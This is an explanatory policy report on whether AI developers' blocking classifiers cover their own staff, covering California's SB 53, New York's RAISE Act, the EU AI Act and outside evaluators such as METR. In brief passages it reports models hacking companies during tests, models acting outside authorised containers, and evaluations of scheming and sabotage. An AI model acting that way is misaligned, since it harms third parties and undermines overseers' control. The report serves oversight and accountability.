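Anthropic's security controls would not act on such a conversation, but its separate screening of internal traffic for misuse might. Of the measures the three companies describe, this screening is the most clearly aimed at such a case. If it covered the chat tool's traffic, it would probably flag the employee after the first few answers.

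The outcome would be very different if the same employee tried to copy the weights. At Anthropic, both the two-person approval and the limits on outgoing data would apply. Its 2024 plans also included decoy files that look like model weights and raise an alarm when opened. OpenAI requires approval from several people and keeps detailed logs. For similar protection against the 40 questions, a company would need a blocking classifier on the chat tool, or at least software that scans every conversation soon after it happens.

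## What the law requires developers to disclose about internal safeguards

No law in California, New York or the European Union clearly requires a developer to tell the public which safeguards apply to its own staff. California requires large developers to publish how they approach the risks of internal use, and New York will do the same from January 2027, but in both states the companies largely decide what to include. Summaries of the companies' risk assessments go to government offices, which keep them confidential. The EU's rules call for the most detail, but it is unsettled whether they apply to a model that only the developer's staff use.

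| Question | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What must they disclose about internal use? | Their approach to catastrophic risk, and summaries of their assessments | The same, with the approach described "in detail" | How they use the model, and how its versions differ in safeguards |
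| Must they name the safeguards on staff? | No | No, but the regulator can add requirements | Probably, if the Act covers the model |
| Who sees the information? | The public sees the framework, the state's emergency office the summaries | The public sees the framework, the financial regulator the summaries | The AI Office sees the full reports, the public at most a summary |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

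### California's internal-use clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

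A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. One of the ten is "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". The framework must also cover how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders.

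The clause doesn't require the company to name any safeguard. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company could probably meet the requirement by writing that it relies on background checks and access limits for its staff, with no classifiers.

SB 53 also leaves "internal use" undefined, so it is unclear whether the term covers contractors. Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Contractors who rate a model's answers are evaluating it, so giving them access probably isn't deployment. It may be internal use, but a company could argue that people who work for another firm are not internal.

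The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the clause further. The risk must be that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
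- evade the control of its developer or user

The first description covers an employee who gets a model's help with a pathogen, but an employee who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid may not fit any of them, because a person is overseeing the model throughout. A company could therefore have a sound legal reason to leave out of its framework much of the hacking that its staff might use a model for.

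A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why. If a company redacted a passage about staff access, readers should therefore be able to tell that something had been removed.

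Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. The report can be part of a system card. This requirement doesn't apply to models the company never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

### Confidential summaries and reportable incidents

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing. On its web page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology directs companies to submit these summaries to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

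The public can't obtain the summaries through a public records request, and the office must limit access to officials with a specific need to know. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report on safety incidents, but the law doesn't require the report to cover the summaries.

It is also unclear how much the officials will learn from the summaries. A company could write in a short summary that it had assessed the risk from insiders and found it low, without mentioning that 2,000 people could use the model with no classifier. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports but not the summaries, and it gives the office no express power to demand the assessments behind them.

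A company must report a failed safeguard only if the failure meets the definition of a critical safety incident. Most categories of incident require actual harm, such as a death caused by stolen weights. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

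Anthropic's lapse with its contractors continued for a few months after SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic found no clear misuse, and the models were not deceiving anyone, so under the statute's definition of an incident, it probably had no duty to report the lapse. The public knows about the lapse because Anthropic disclosed it in a Risk Report.

### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

A company's own employees are the most likely to notice when its public statements about staff are wrong. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true, and can make it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but the law doesn't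 list journalists.

Covered employees have fairly strong protection. If an employee sues and shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter.

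SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the office chat tool and finds its classifier switched off may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves, still applies to that engineer.

The whistleblower protections don't cover contractors either. The California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the late changes. In Anthropic's lapse, contractors were the ones using the models without working classifiers, and red-teamers among them could have noticed that dangerous requests were getting through.

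### How the companies' documents compare with the clause

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its compliance document for California and the EU, applies its risk processes internally only "in some cases" and only to risks from models circumventing oversight. In SB 53, the clause on internal use ends with "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", which makes circumvention one example of the risks covered. OpenAI seems to have borrowed the phrase but made that example the only risk covered.

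The statute is clearly broader. The word "including" makes circumvention one example of a risk from internal use, while OpenAI makes it the only one that its processes address for unreleased models. The statute also covers internal use of the company's frontier models in general. An employee who uses an unreleased model to plan a biological attack creates a risk "resulting from the internal use" of that model, whether or not anyone circumvents anything.

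OpenAI may still be complying with SB 53, which requires a company to describe its approach. OpenAI could argue that its framework as a whole does this. The framework also covers approval for internal use, staff screening and monitoring for anomalies, and its definition of systemic risk includes harm from the "use" of a model. OpenAI writes that the framework covers frontier models as California defines them, with no exception for unreleased ones.

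The Attorney General could reply that the scope sentence excludes unreleased models from those processes for every risk except circumvention. That seems the better reading. OpenAI could settle the matter by replacing "with respect to" with "including".

Anthropic also has a compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic's announcement, it covers cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, loss of control, protection of model weights and responses to incidents. The announcement doesn't mention employees' use, but that is weak evidence that the framework omits it, because the law requires the framework to address internal use. Anthropic's legally binding statements about staff use should therefore be in the framework.

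Anthropic calls its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If it broke a promise made only in that policy, it could argue that it had still complied with the framework SB 53 requires. OpenAI could make the same argument about its Preparedness Framework. The Attorney General might respond that both policies meet the statute's definition of a framework, which is any documented set of protocols to manage catastrophic risk. Either way, the ban on misleading statements also covers what a company writes about its safeguards in a voluntary policy.

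Anthropic also wrote that the law ensures developers can't quietly abandon their commitments later. A company can still weaken its framework, however, if it publishes the change and a justification.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework addresses misuse by staff more directly than OpenAI's scope sentence does, since it states that baseline controls are enough. If Google relies on this framework to comply with SB 53, that statement would probably satisfy the internal-use clause, because the law doesn't require a strict approach. Google would still have to maintain the controls it describes. Its assessment that these controls "effectively" address the risk would also be a statement about managing catastrophic risk, so it must not be materially misleading.

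### When "our classifiers cover our staff" would be unlawful

Suppose a large developer with 5,000 employees writes on its website, "Our classifiers against biological weapons cover our staff," but 2,000 of its engineers use an internal tool with no classifier.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. The company's sentence is on a subject the ban covers, because expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed dangers and a classifier is a way of managing it. The ban also covers statements outside official documents, so one made on a web page, in an interview or in a survey answer could break it.

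The Attorney General would have a better chance of showing that the sentence is misleading than that it is false, because the classifiers do cover 3,000 employees. Many readers would assume that they cover nearly everyone, when 40 per cent of employees work without them. The company might answer that "our staff" describes the normal arrangement, not every employee.

The misleading part must also be material, a term SB 53 doesn't define. In American securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a court might adapt that test. Someone judging the risk of insider misuse would want to know if 2,000 engineers could use an unprotected model, but would probably care much less about 20 biosecurity testers using one on a locked-down system.

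A misleading statement is lawful if the company made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances. If the person who approved the statement knew about the engineers' tool, the company would find it very hard to claim this exception. If the company sincerely believed that every tool had a classifier but had never checked, it acted in good faith, though a court might find that belief unreasonable. If it had tested every tool a month earlier and a software update had since disconnected one tool's classifier, the exception would probably apply until the company discovered the fault. After that, it could not safely repeat the statement.

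Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is the closest real case. Anthropic overlooked the contractors' platforms in the report, and nothing in its later account suggests that it knew the classifiers were off there, so it could easily argue that it acted in good faith. It is less clear whether it was reasonable to publish a risk rating without having tested those platforms. The Attorney General would also have to identify a statement that the omission made misleading, because SB 53 doesn't prohibit omissions by themselves.

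The result could change if the company put its promise in its framework. A large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its framework, and the size of the fine depends on the severity of the violation. The good-faith exception does not help here because it applies only to the ban on misleading statements. If the framework promises classifiers on all staff use and a software fault disconnects one tool from them, the company has failed to comply, even if it was careful and honest. This gives a cautious company a reason to keep specific promises about staff out of its framework.

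| What the company publishes | What is true | Likely position in California |
|---|---|---|
| "Our classifiers cover all our staff" | 2,000 engineers are exempt, and the company knows | Unlawful |
| "Our classifiers cover our staff" | The same | Probably unlawful, as misleading |
| "Our classifiers cover our staff" | A recent fault has disconnected one tool, and the company doesn't know | Probably lawful |
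| "We will apply classifiers to all staff use", in its framework | The same fault | Probably a violation, with no good-faith exception |
| "We may apply classifiers to staff use" | No staff are behind classifiers | Probably lawful, unless the context implies that some are |
| Nothing about classifiers | No staff are behind classifiers | Lawful under this ban |

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. The maximum was $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis, which also lists the good-faith exception among the late changes. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

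The Attorney General would first have to find out about the tool the 2,000 engineers use. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. This criticism is particularly fair for staff use, because only someone with internal access can test the engineers' tool, whereas a customer can test a public product by sending it a dangerous request.

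### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows SB 53 closely, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same internal-use clause, and the same ban on misleading statements, including its good-faith exception.

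The act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model that a Californian company uses only at its headquarters might therefore fall outside the act, unless employees in a New York office can use it too.

New York's law differs slightly from California's in ways that could produce more information about staff. It requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" internal-use risk, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" the risk. A framework with one vague sentence about employees would therefore be harder to defend in New York. The developer must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

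The New York office may share these summaries with other government bodies, and it has to consider sending them to the state's attorney general, who enforces the act. In a case like the 2,000 engineers, a company might tell the public that its classifiers cover staff but mention the exemption in its confidential summary. The attorney general could then compare the two statements. SB 53 allows California's officials to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but has no similar provision for the summaries.

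The office can also make rules, and may consider additional requirements for reporting or publication. Without a new law, it could ask every large developer what share of its employees and contractors use models with blocking classifiers, but whether it will is unknown.

Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states define such an incident the same way, so a broken classifier that harmed nobody would probably not count. The amended act has no whistleblower section, so an employee in New York who reported a false statement about staff safeguards would have to rely on other laws for protection.

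### Whether EU duties reach a model used only internally

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, but those that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

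For the models it covers, the Code comes closer than either state's law to requiring companies to disclose their safeguards on staff. Signatories must give the European AI Office, which supervises these models, a report on each model. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, the report's contents include all the security measures in place and how the company has used the model and expects to use it, for example to develop or oversee other models. The Code defines "use" to include the company's own use.

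The same part of the Code, as quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), requires a company to describe the versions it sells "and/or" uses, "including differences in systemic risk mitigations". Suppose a signatory sells a model behind classifiers and gives 300 employees a version without them. The company should describe this difference to the AI Office because the classifiers are a safeguard against systemic risk, but it doesn't clearly have to add that 300 people have the unprotected version.

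The public gets much less. Under the Code, signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive details. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its EU framework, so there is presumably a fuller version that the public hasn't seen.

These duties apply to an internal-only model only if the Act covers it, which depends on two phrases. The Act treats an AI system, such as a chat tool, separately from the model that runs it. A company "puts into service" a system when it supplies the system for first use, including for its own use in the EU. It "places on the market" a system or model when it first makes it available on the EU market. The Act covers AI systems in both cases, but mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing on the market.

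Pistillo argues that the Act can still reach the model, in four steps:

1. The developer builds its unreleased model into an internal tool, such as a chat assistant or a coding agent.
2. The tool is an AI system. When the developer gives it to staff in the EU, it puts the system into service for its own use.
3. According to recital 97 of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
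4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, although no customer can use the model.

A simpler argument is that a company places a model on the market when it uses the model in its own business. The European Commission's guidelines lend this some support by listing a model used for internal processes as an example. Pistillo finds the argument less persuasive because it would leave little difference between the two phrases.

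The main counterargument is that the same recital excludes a provider's own model from these duties if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and nobody's rights are affected. The Act itself also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and systems and models made solely for scientific research. A developer could argue that most of what its staff do with an unreleased model is research.

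Both sides rely partly on a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but cannot by itself create a duty or an exemption. Pistillo treats the question as open but concludes that internal deployment could bring a model under the Act unless its sole purpose is scientific research. Testing before internal deployment would remain outside the Act.

Whether the exclusion covers Model 2 depends on how Anthropic uses its output. If the code and data it produces for Anthropic's staff go into products that customers use, that work is hard to describe as inessential to those products. The exclusion would more plausibly cover an unreleased model that only answered questions from the finance department. Yet an employee could ask either model about pathogens, so whether a model is excluded doesn't reflect the risk of insider misuse.

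For the Act to apply, the developer's use must also have a link to the EU. Pistillo notes that a company might not avoid the Act by keeping the model away from its European offices if those offices use the model's output, such as research results from a system in California.

The dispute matters less for models that the company later sells. The duties apply throughout a covered model's life, including development before release. Signatories of the Code should continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they judge its systemic risk acceptable. An assessment of a released model should therefore cover the weeks when only staff could use it.

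The possible fines are far larger than in the American states. A company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. It can also be fined for giving misleading information when the Commission requests it, so a false answer about staff exemptions could lead to a fine even if the public never saw it.

### What IAPS wants companies to report

Since the laws leave so much to the companies, Maheshwari and colleagues propose a standard report on internal use that would suit all three regimes. They wrote the proposal for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, and acknowledge that several of their recommendations go beyond what the laws require.

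Their proposal would have companies report any internal system that poses a higher risk than anything they have released, whether because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes its behaviour harder to predict. A released model with its classifiers switched off for staff would therefore count, as would a version that refuses fewer requests, even if it was no more capable than the released model.

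For each such system, the company would argue that internal use adds little risk beyond what public models and other tools already create. If new evidence weakened that argument, the company would have 14 days to update its report. Otherwise it would report every quarter, since small changes can add up.

The report would cover misbehaving models and malicious insiders separately, so a company couldn't answer a question about staff by describing how it monitors its AI agents. For insiders, IAPS recommends evidence about three things.

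| Factor | Question | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Means | How much could the model help an insider do harm? | Weapons-related tests compared with public models; whether the model refuses harmful requests from authorised staff |
| Motive | How likely is an insider to want to? | Background checks for high-risk roles; security violations; how many people the company has flagged |
| Opportunity | Could an insider do it undetected? | Numbers of employees and contractors at each level of access; how many can use versions with reduced filters; whether the company logs all interactions |

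The last row would have been the most useful in the cases described so far. A count of contractors with access to unfiltered versions might have led Anthropic to discover its 50,000, if someone had checked the actual settings rather than just counting approved exemptions. At Google, the count would help show how many employees work without classifiers.

IAPS also recommends penetration tests focused on insiders, including insiders helped by a foreign intelligence service, and recommends that companies present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. Its list of questions covers access, logging and misuse prevention in general, but doesn't specifically include what share of staff traffic passes through a blocking classifier. A regulator would need to add that question to check a claim like "our classifiers cover our staff."

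The proposal's main drawback is that the public would see little of this evidence, because the part on insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex. Companies could still publish only the percentage of staff whose model use is subject to classifiers. An insider would learn very little from that figure that they couldn't learn by using the company's tools.

Maheshwari and colleagues accept that the value of their framework depends on how well regulators can judge what companies submit.

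### Federal proposals in late 2026

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's rules on internal use could stay in force.

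Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This requirement would not cover the weeks before release when only staff have the model, or models the company never releases. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not by itself require a company to apply classifiers to staff use.

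The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, could reveal the most about the safeguards that apply to developers' own staff. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. In principle, they could send a dangerous test request from an ordinary employee's account and see whether anything blocked it. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but it is unclear whether that rule would cover an employee who deliberately used a model to make a weapon. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

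## Who outside the company can check

Few outsiders can get the internal evidence needed to confirm that a developer's classifiers cover its staff. Anthropic began giving six people from METR employee-like access in October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. Neither arrangement appears to have produced a public test of whether a safeguard stops an employee from getting dangerous help.

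### Evidence that would confirm a claim about staff

The most direct evidence is the routing settings, which determine which classifiers check a request and whether a flagged request is blocked. In Anthropic's lapse with its contractors, a single setting turned off the blocking. An outsider who read the settings for every internal tool would know where the classifiers are supposed to run, but would still have to confirm that the live systems match.

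A list of exemptions proves little by itself because it contains only approved exemptions. Even an accurate list could have left out all of Anthropic's contractors. The list becomes useful when someone compares it with the routing settings, because any exemption in the settings that is missing from the list is a mistake or an abuse.

A tester can check whether the safeguards apply to staff by signing in with an ordinary employee's access, such as an accountant's, and sending a request that the public product blocks. The tester also needs to see the classifier's record, because a refusal by the model can look like a block by the classifier. They need a complete list of internal tools as well. If one of 100 tools lacks a classifier, a tester who tries 20 at random has an 80 per cent chance of missing it.

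Counts of blocked and exempt traffic would show how much of the staff's use the classifiers screen, and they can also reveal a fault. Suppose the classifiers flag one customer request in 100,000, including false alarms, and staff send 10 million requests a month through an internal tool. Even if staff requests set off the classifiers at only a tenth of that rate, the tool should produce about ten flags a month. If the flags are independent, a month with none would happen by chance about once in 22,000 months, so a count of zero would strongly suggest that the classifiers or their log isn't working.

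| Evidence | Who inside can see it | Which outsiders might see it today |
|---|---|---|
| Routing settings | Engineers who run the systems | METR's team at Anthropic, if its access extends that far |
| List of exemptions | Whoever approves them | The same team, on the same condition |
| Results of test requests | Any employee, for the tools they use | The same team, if its accounts work like ordinary ones |
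| Counts of blocked and exempt traffic | Staff who run the safeguards | The same team, if Anthropic collects the counts and shares them |

OpenAI's assessors might see the company's equivalent records if their agreements cover them. Government offices receive summaries of risk assessments under the laws described earlier, but the summaries need not include any of this evidence. Anthropic's uniformity tests come close to the evidence in the third row, but the tests it described in February covered only customer-facing environments.

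### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) compares METR's team to examiners that regulators station inside banks. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

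The purpose of the arrangement seems broad enough to include safeguards on staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access. Amodei wrote that the evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. Anthropic's current policy doesn't clearly promise that blocking classifiers apply to employees, so METR would have little to verify if it looked only at commitments. Because the role also includes practices, METR could report what the classifiers do on internal tools even if Anthropic has never promised anything about them.

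METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first assessment with this level of access, examines a different subject, how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than "narrow". In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

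Suppose that, under the same terms, METR found 2,000 engineers working without classifiers and Anthropic redacted the number. METR could still write that an important finding about staff safeguards rested on redacted evidence. Readers would know there was a problem, or at least a disputed fact, but not its size. Anthropic would find it hard to justify such a redaction with the reason it gave METR in November, that the removed information could speed up other developers.

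Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all, because METR has too few people, is too close to the company, and has only the authority that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

How much these objections matter depends on the task. Judging whether a model might secretly resist human control relies heavily on expert opinion, which friendship could bias. Whether a classifier stops a given request is easier to establish, and six people could test many tools in a week. METR could also repeat the test after each software update, which fits Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman's view that repeatable tests matter alongside access. But an evaluator still has to choose to run the test, and Anthropic could end the arrangement if it disliked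 the results, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

The accounts METR uses also limit what it can check. If Anthropic has set them up with a researcher's permissions, a request from one of them shows only what happens when a researcher makes that request. To see what happens to other staff, METR would need to borrow or imitate the accounts of a recruiter, an engineer and a contractor.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face in October. METR has more access than Anthropic's other evaluators and broader rights to publish. SecureBio is the most obvious candidate to test biological classifiers from staff accounts, since it has already compared the responses of OpenAI's models with their classifiers on and off.

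Most other outside testing can't show whether the safeguards cover staff, because the testers don't use staff accounts. Anthropic says on its voluntary commitments page that it runs internal evaluations on its own infrastructure, while external evaluators use the API. Sending dangerous requests through the API doesn't show how a chat tool open only to employees would respond to them. The same page lists the British and American governments' AI testing institutes among the evaluators of Anthropic's models, and a certificate for the company's AI management system, but neither the evaluations nor the certificate involves a test from a staff account.

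### What OpenAI, Google and others allow

OpenAI described its agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). They are METR, Apollo Research, and two organisations that study what happens inside AI models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

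The assessors' specialities suggest that their work will mostly concern the models' own conduct. According to its *Scheming research* page, Apollo Research assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026. OpenAI described the outside assessments of the earlier GPT-5 in similar terms, but said they also covered hacking and planning laboratory work. A tester can measure how well a model plans laboratory work without finding out which employees can ask it to. Safeguards against misuse by staff could fall within one of the four scopes, but none of the assessors is an obvious choice to check them.

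Agreement on what assessors may publish was hard to reach. Amodei said in September that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed their "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to observe the evaluators at work. Another would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

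Advance notice would be a particular problem in a test of staff safeguards. If engineers know that a tester will try the contractors' platform on Tuesday, they can check its classifier on Monday. That would improve safety on Tuesday, but the result would be poor evidence of how well the classifier worked over the previous month. Surprise tests would be more informative, but an evaluator can run them only if nobody has to approve each one.

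The best-documented outside access to Google's internal AI use is the pilot that METR ran with four companies in February and March 2026. The companies told METR how they used and monitored AI internally, and METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one. METR designed the exercise to cover whole companies and to be repeated periodically without waiting for a product launch, so it suits staff use better than a release test does.

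The pilot did not examine Google's claim about insider misuse, but a future round could. METR would only need to also ask each company how many employees and contractors can use a model without its blocking classifiers.

Other developers may also allow outside checks. Anthropic mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. However, a company could keep that promise with an audit that doesn't cover how its own staff use its models.

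### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders have examined parts of Anthropic's risk reports more closely than anything else related to the company's internal use of its models. Their reviews show what problems reviewers can find when they have access to private material. But none of METR's reviews covers the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed its lapse with the contractors.

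In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research. Anthropic had argued in that section that the risk of catastrophe was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR judged the evidence inadequate because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

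A miscounted answer is a small error, but a similar one could matter in a claim about staff. If a company counted teams that had not replied as having no exemptions, its total would look better than it should, and only someone with the individual replies would notice.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, for an earlier review, Anthropic supplied five passages it had cut from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it also assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. A reviewer can therefore tell the public whether a company has withheld too much without revealing what was withheld.

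METR has reviewed two sections of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version and called it relatively lightweight. They worked under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but the company did not use the veto and made no redactions. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

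This second review drew on a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain than in the public one. Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic added in the private version that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out a doubt that would have changed many readers' understanding of it. "Our classifiers cover our staff" could likewise be defensible but leave out exceptions, which a reviewer with the private text might find.

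Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August report's section on weapons but had not used it. Mowshowitz wrote that if he were a trustee, he would at least request one for the next report, which is due by mid-February 2027. That seems right, because Anthropic had just told readers to expect other faults like the one on its contractors' platforms.

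Outside reviewers might have to ask specifically about staff use. According to a Benzinga article that Webull carried, the updated policy requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions, and allows it to split the review of the unredacted text among several outside reviewers, which makes sense because few people are expert in both biology and AI research. But staff use isn't confined to one section. In August, Anthropic put its detailed description of internal monitoring in an appendix on misalignment and discussed the contractors' lapse under weapons. Two reviewers could each check their own section thoroughly and assume that the other was checking employees' access.

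The 200 or more employees who see the unredacted report can usefully check statements about common tools, but they are poorly placed to check statements about systems few of them use. Someone inside Anthropic must have known that the contractors' platforms existed, yet the company published the February report without considering them.

### The review by a Claude model

Anthropic also asked an instance of its own model Mythos 5 whether the draft of the August report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's codebase. It took 24 minutes, The Next Web reports.

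The resulting review called the section candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. First, one part of the text was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, so some tests leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. The review also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

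The review opens by disclosing a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's account of Claude models. If the model were misaligned, it might have a motive to hide that. This conflict would matter less in a review of staff safeguards, which concern the conduct of people. But Anthropic also trained the reviewer, wrote its question, chose what it could read and decided whether to publish the answer. Outsiders can't rerun the review because they don't have the same records. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing unwelcome criticism, but that doesn't make the review independent.

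The method suits this problem unusually well because a model that can search an entire codebase could list every service that carries an internal-use flag and every tool that sends requests to a model without a classifier, which might take a person weeks. If Anthropic had asked for such a list in 2025, it might well have found the contractors' platforms. METR's team could ask for one now and check a sample of the entries by hand, which would resolve much of the conflict.

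### Questions from legislators

Members of the US Congress have asked Anthropic for internal evidence about security incidents, with limited success. On 10 August 2026, a group of them wrote to Amodei about three cases in which Anthropic's models had hacked companies that did not know about the tests. They complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

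Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, of 2 September, Representative Greg Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and wrote that it did not fully answer most of the questions. The unanswered questions included how often, in the previous year, a model deployed inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container (the closed environment where it was supposed to stay), and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Casar wanted full answers by 15 September.

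One of Casar's objections also applies to statements about staff, though neither letter concerns employees who misuse a model. Anthropic had assured the members that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour in the three incidents. Casar answered that nobody outside the company could evaluate this while it withheld the logs. Outsiders can't evaluate a claim like "our classifiers cover our staff" without evidence either, though here a test from a staff account could replace the logs.

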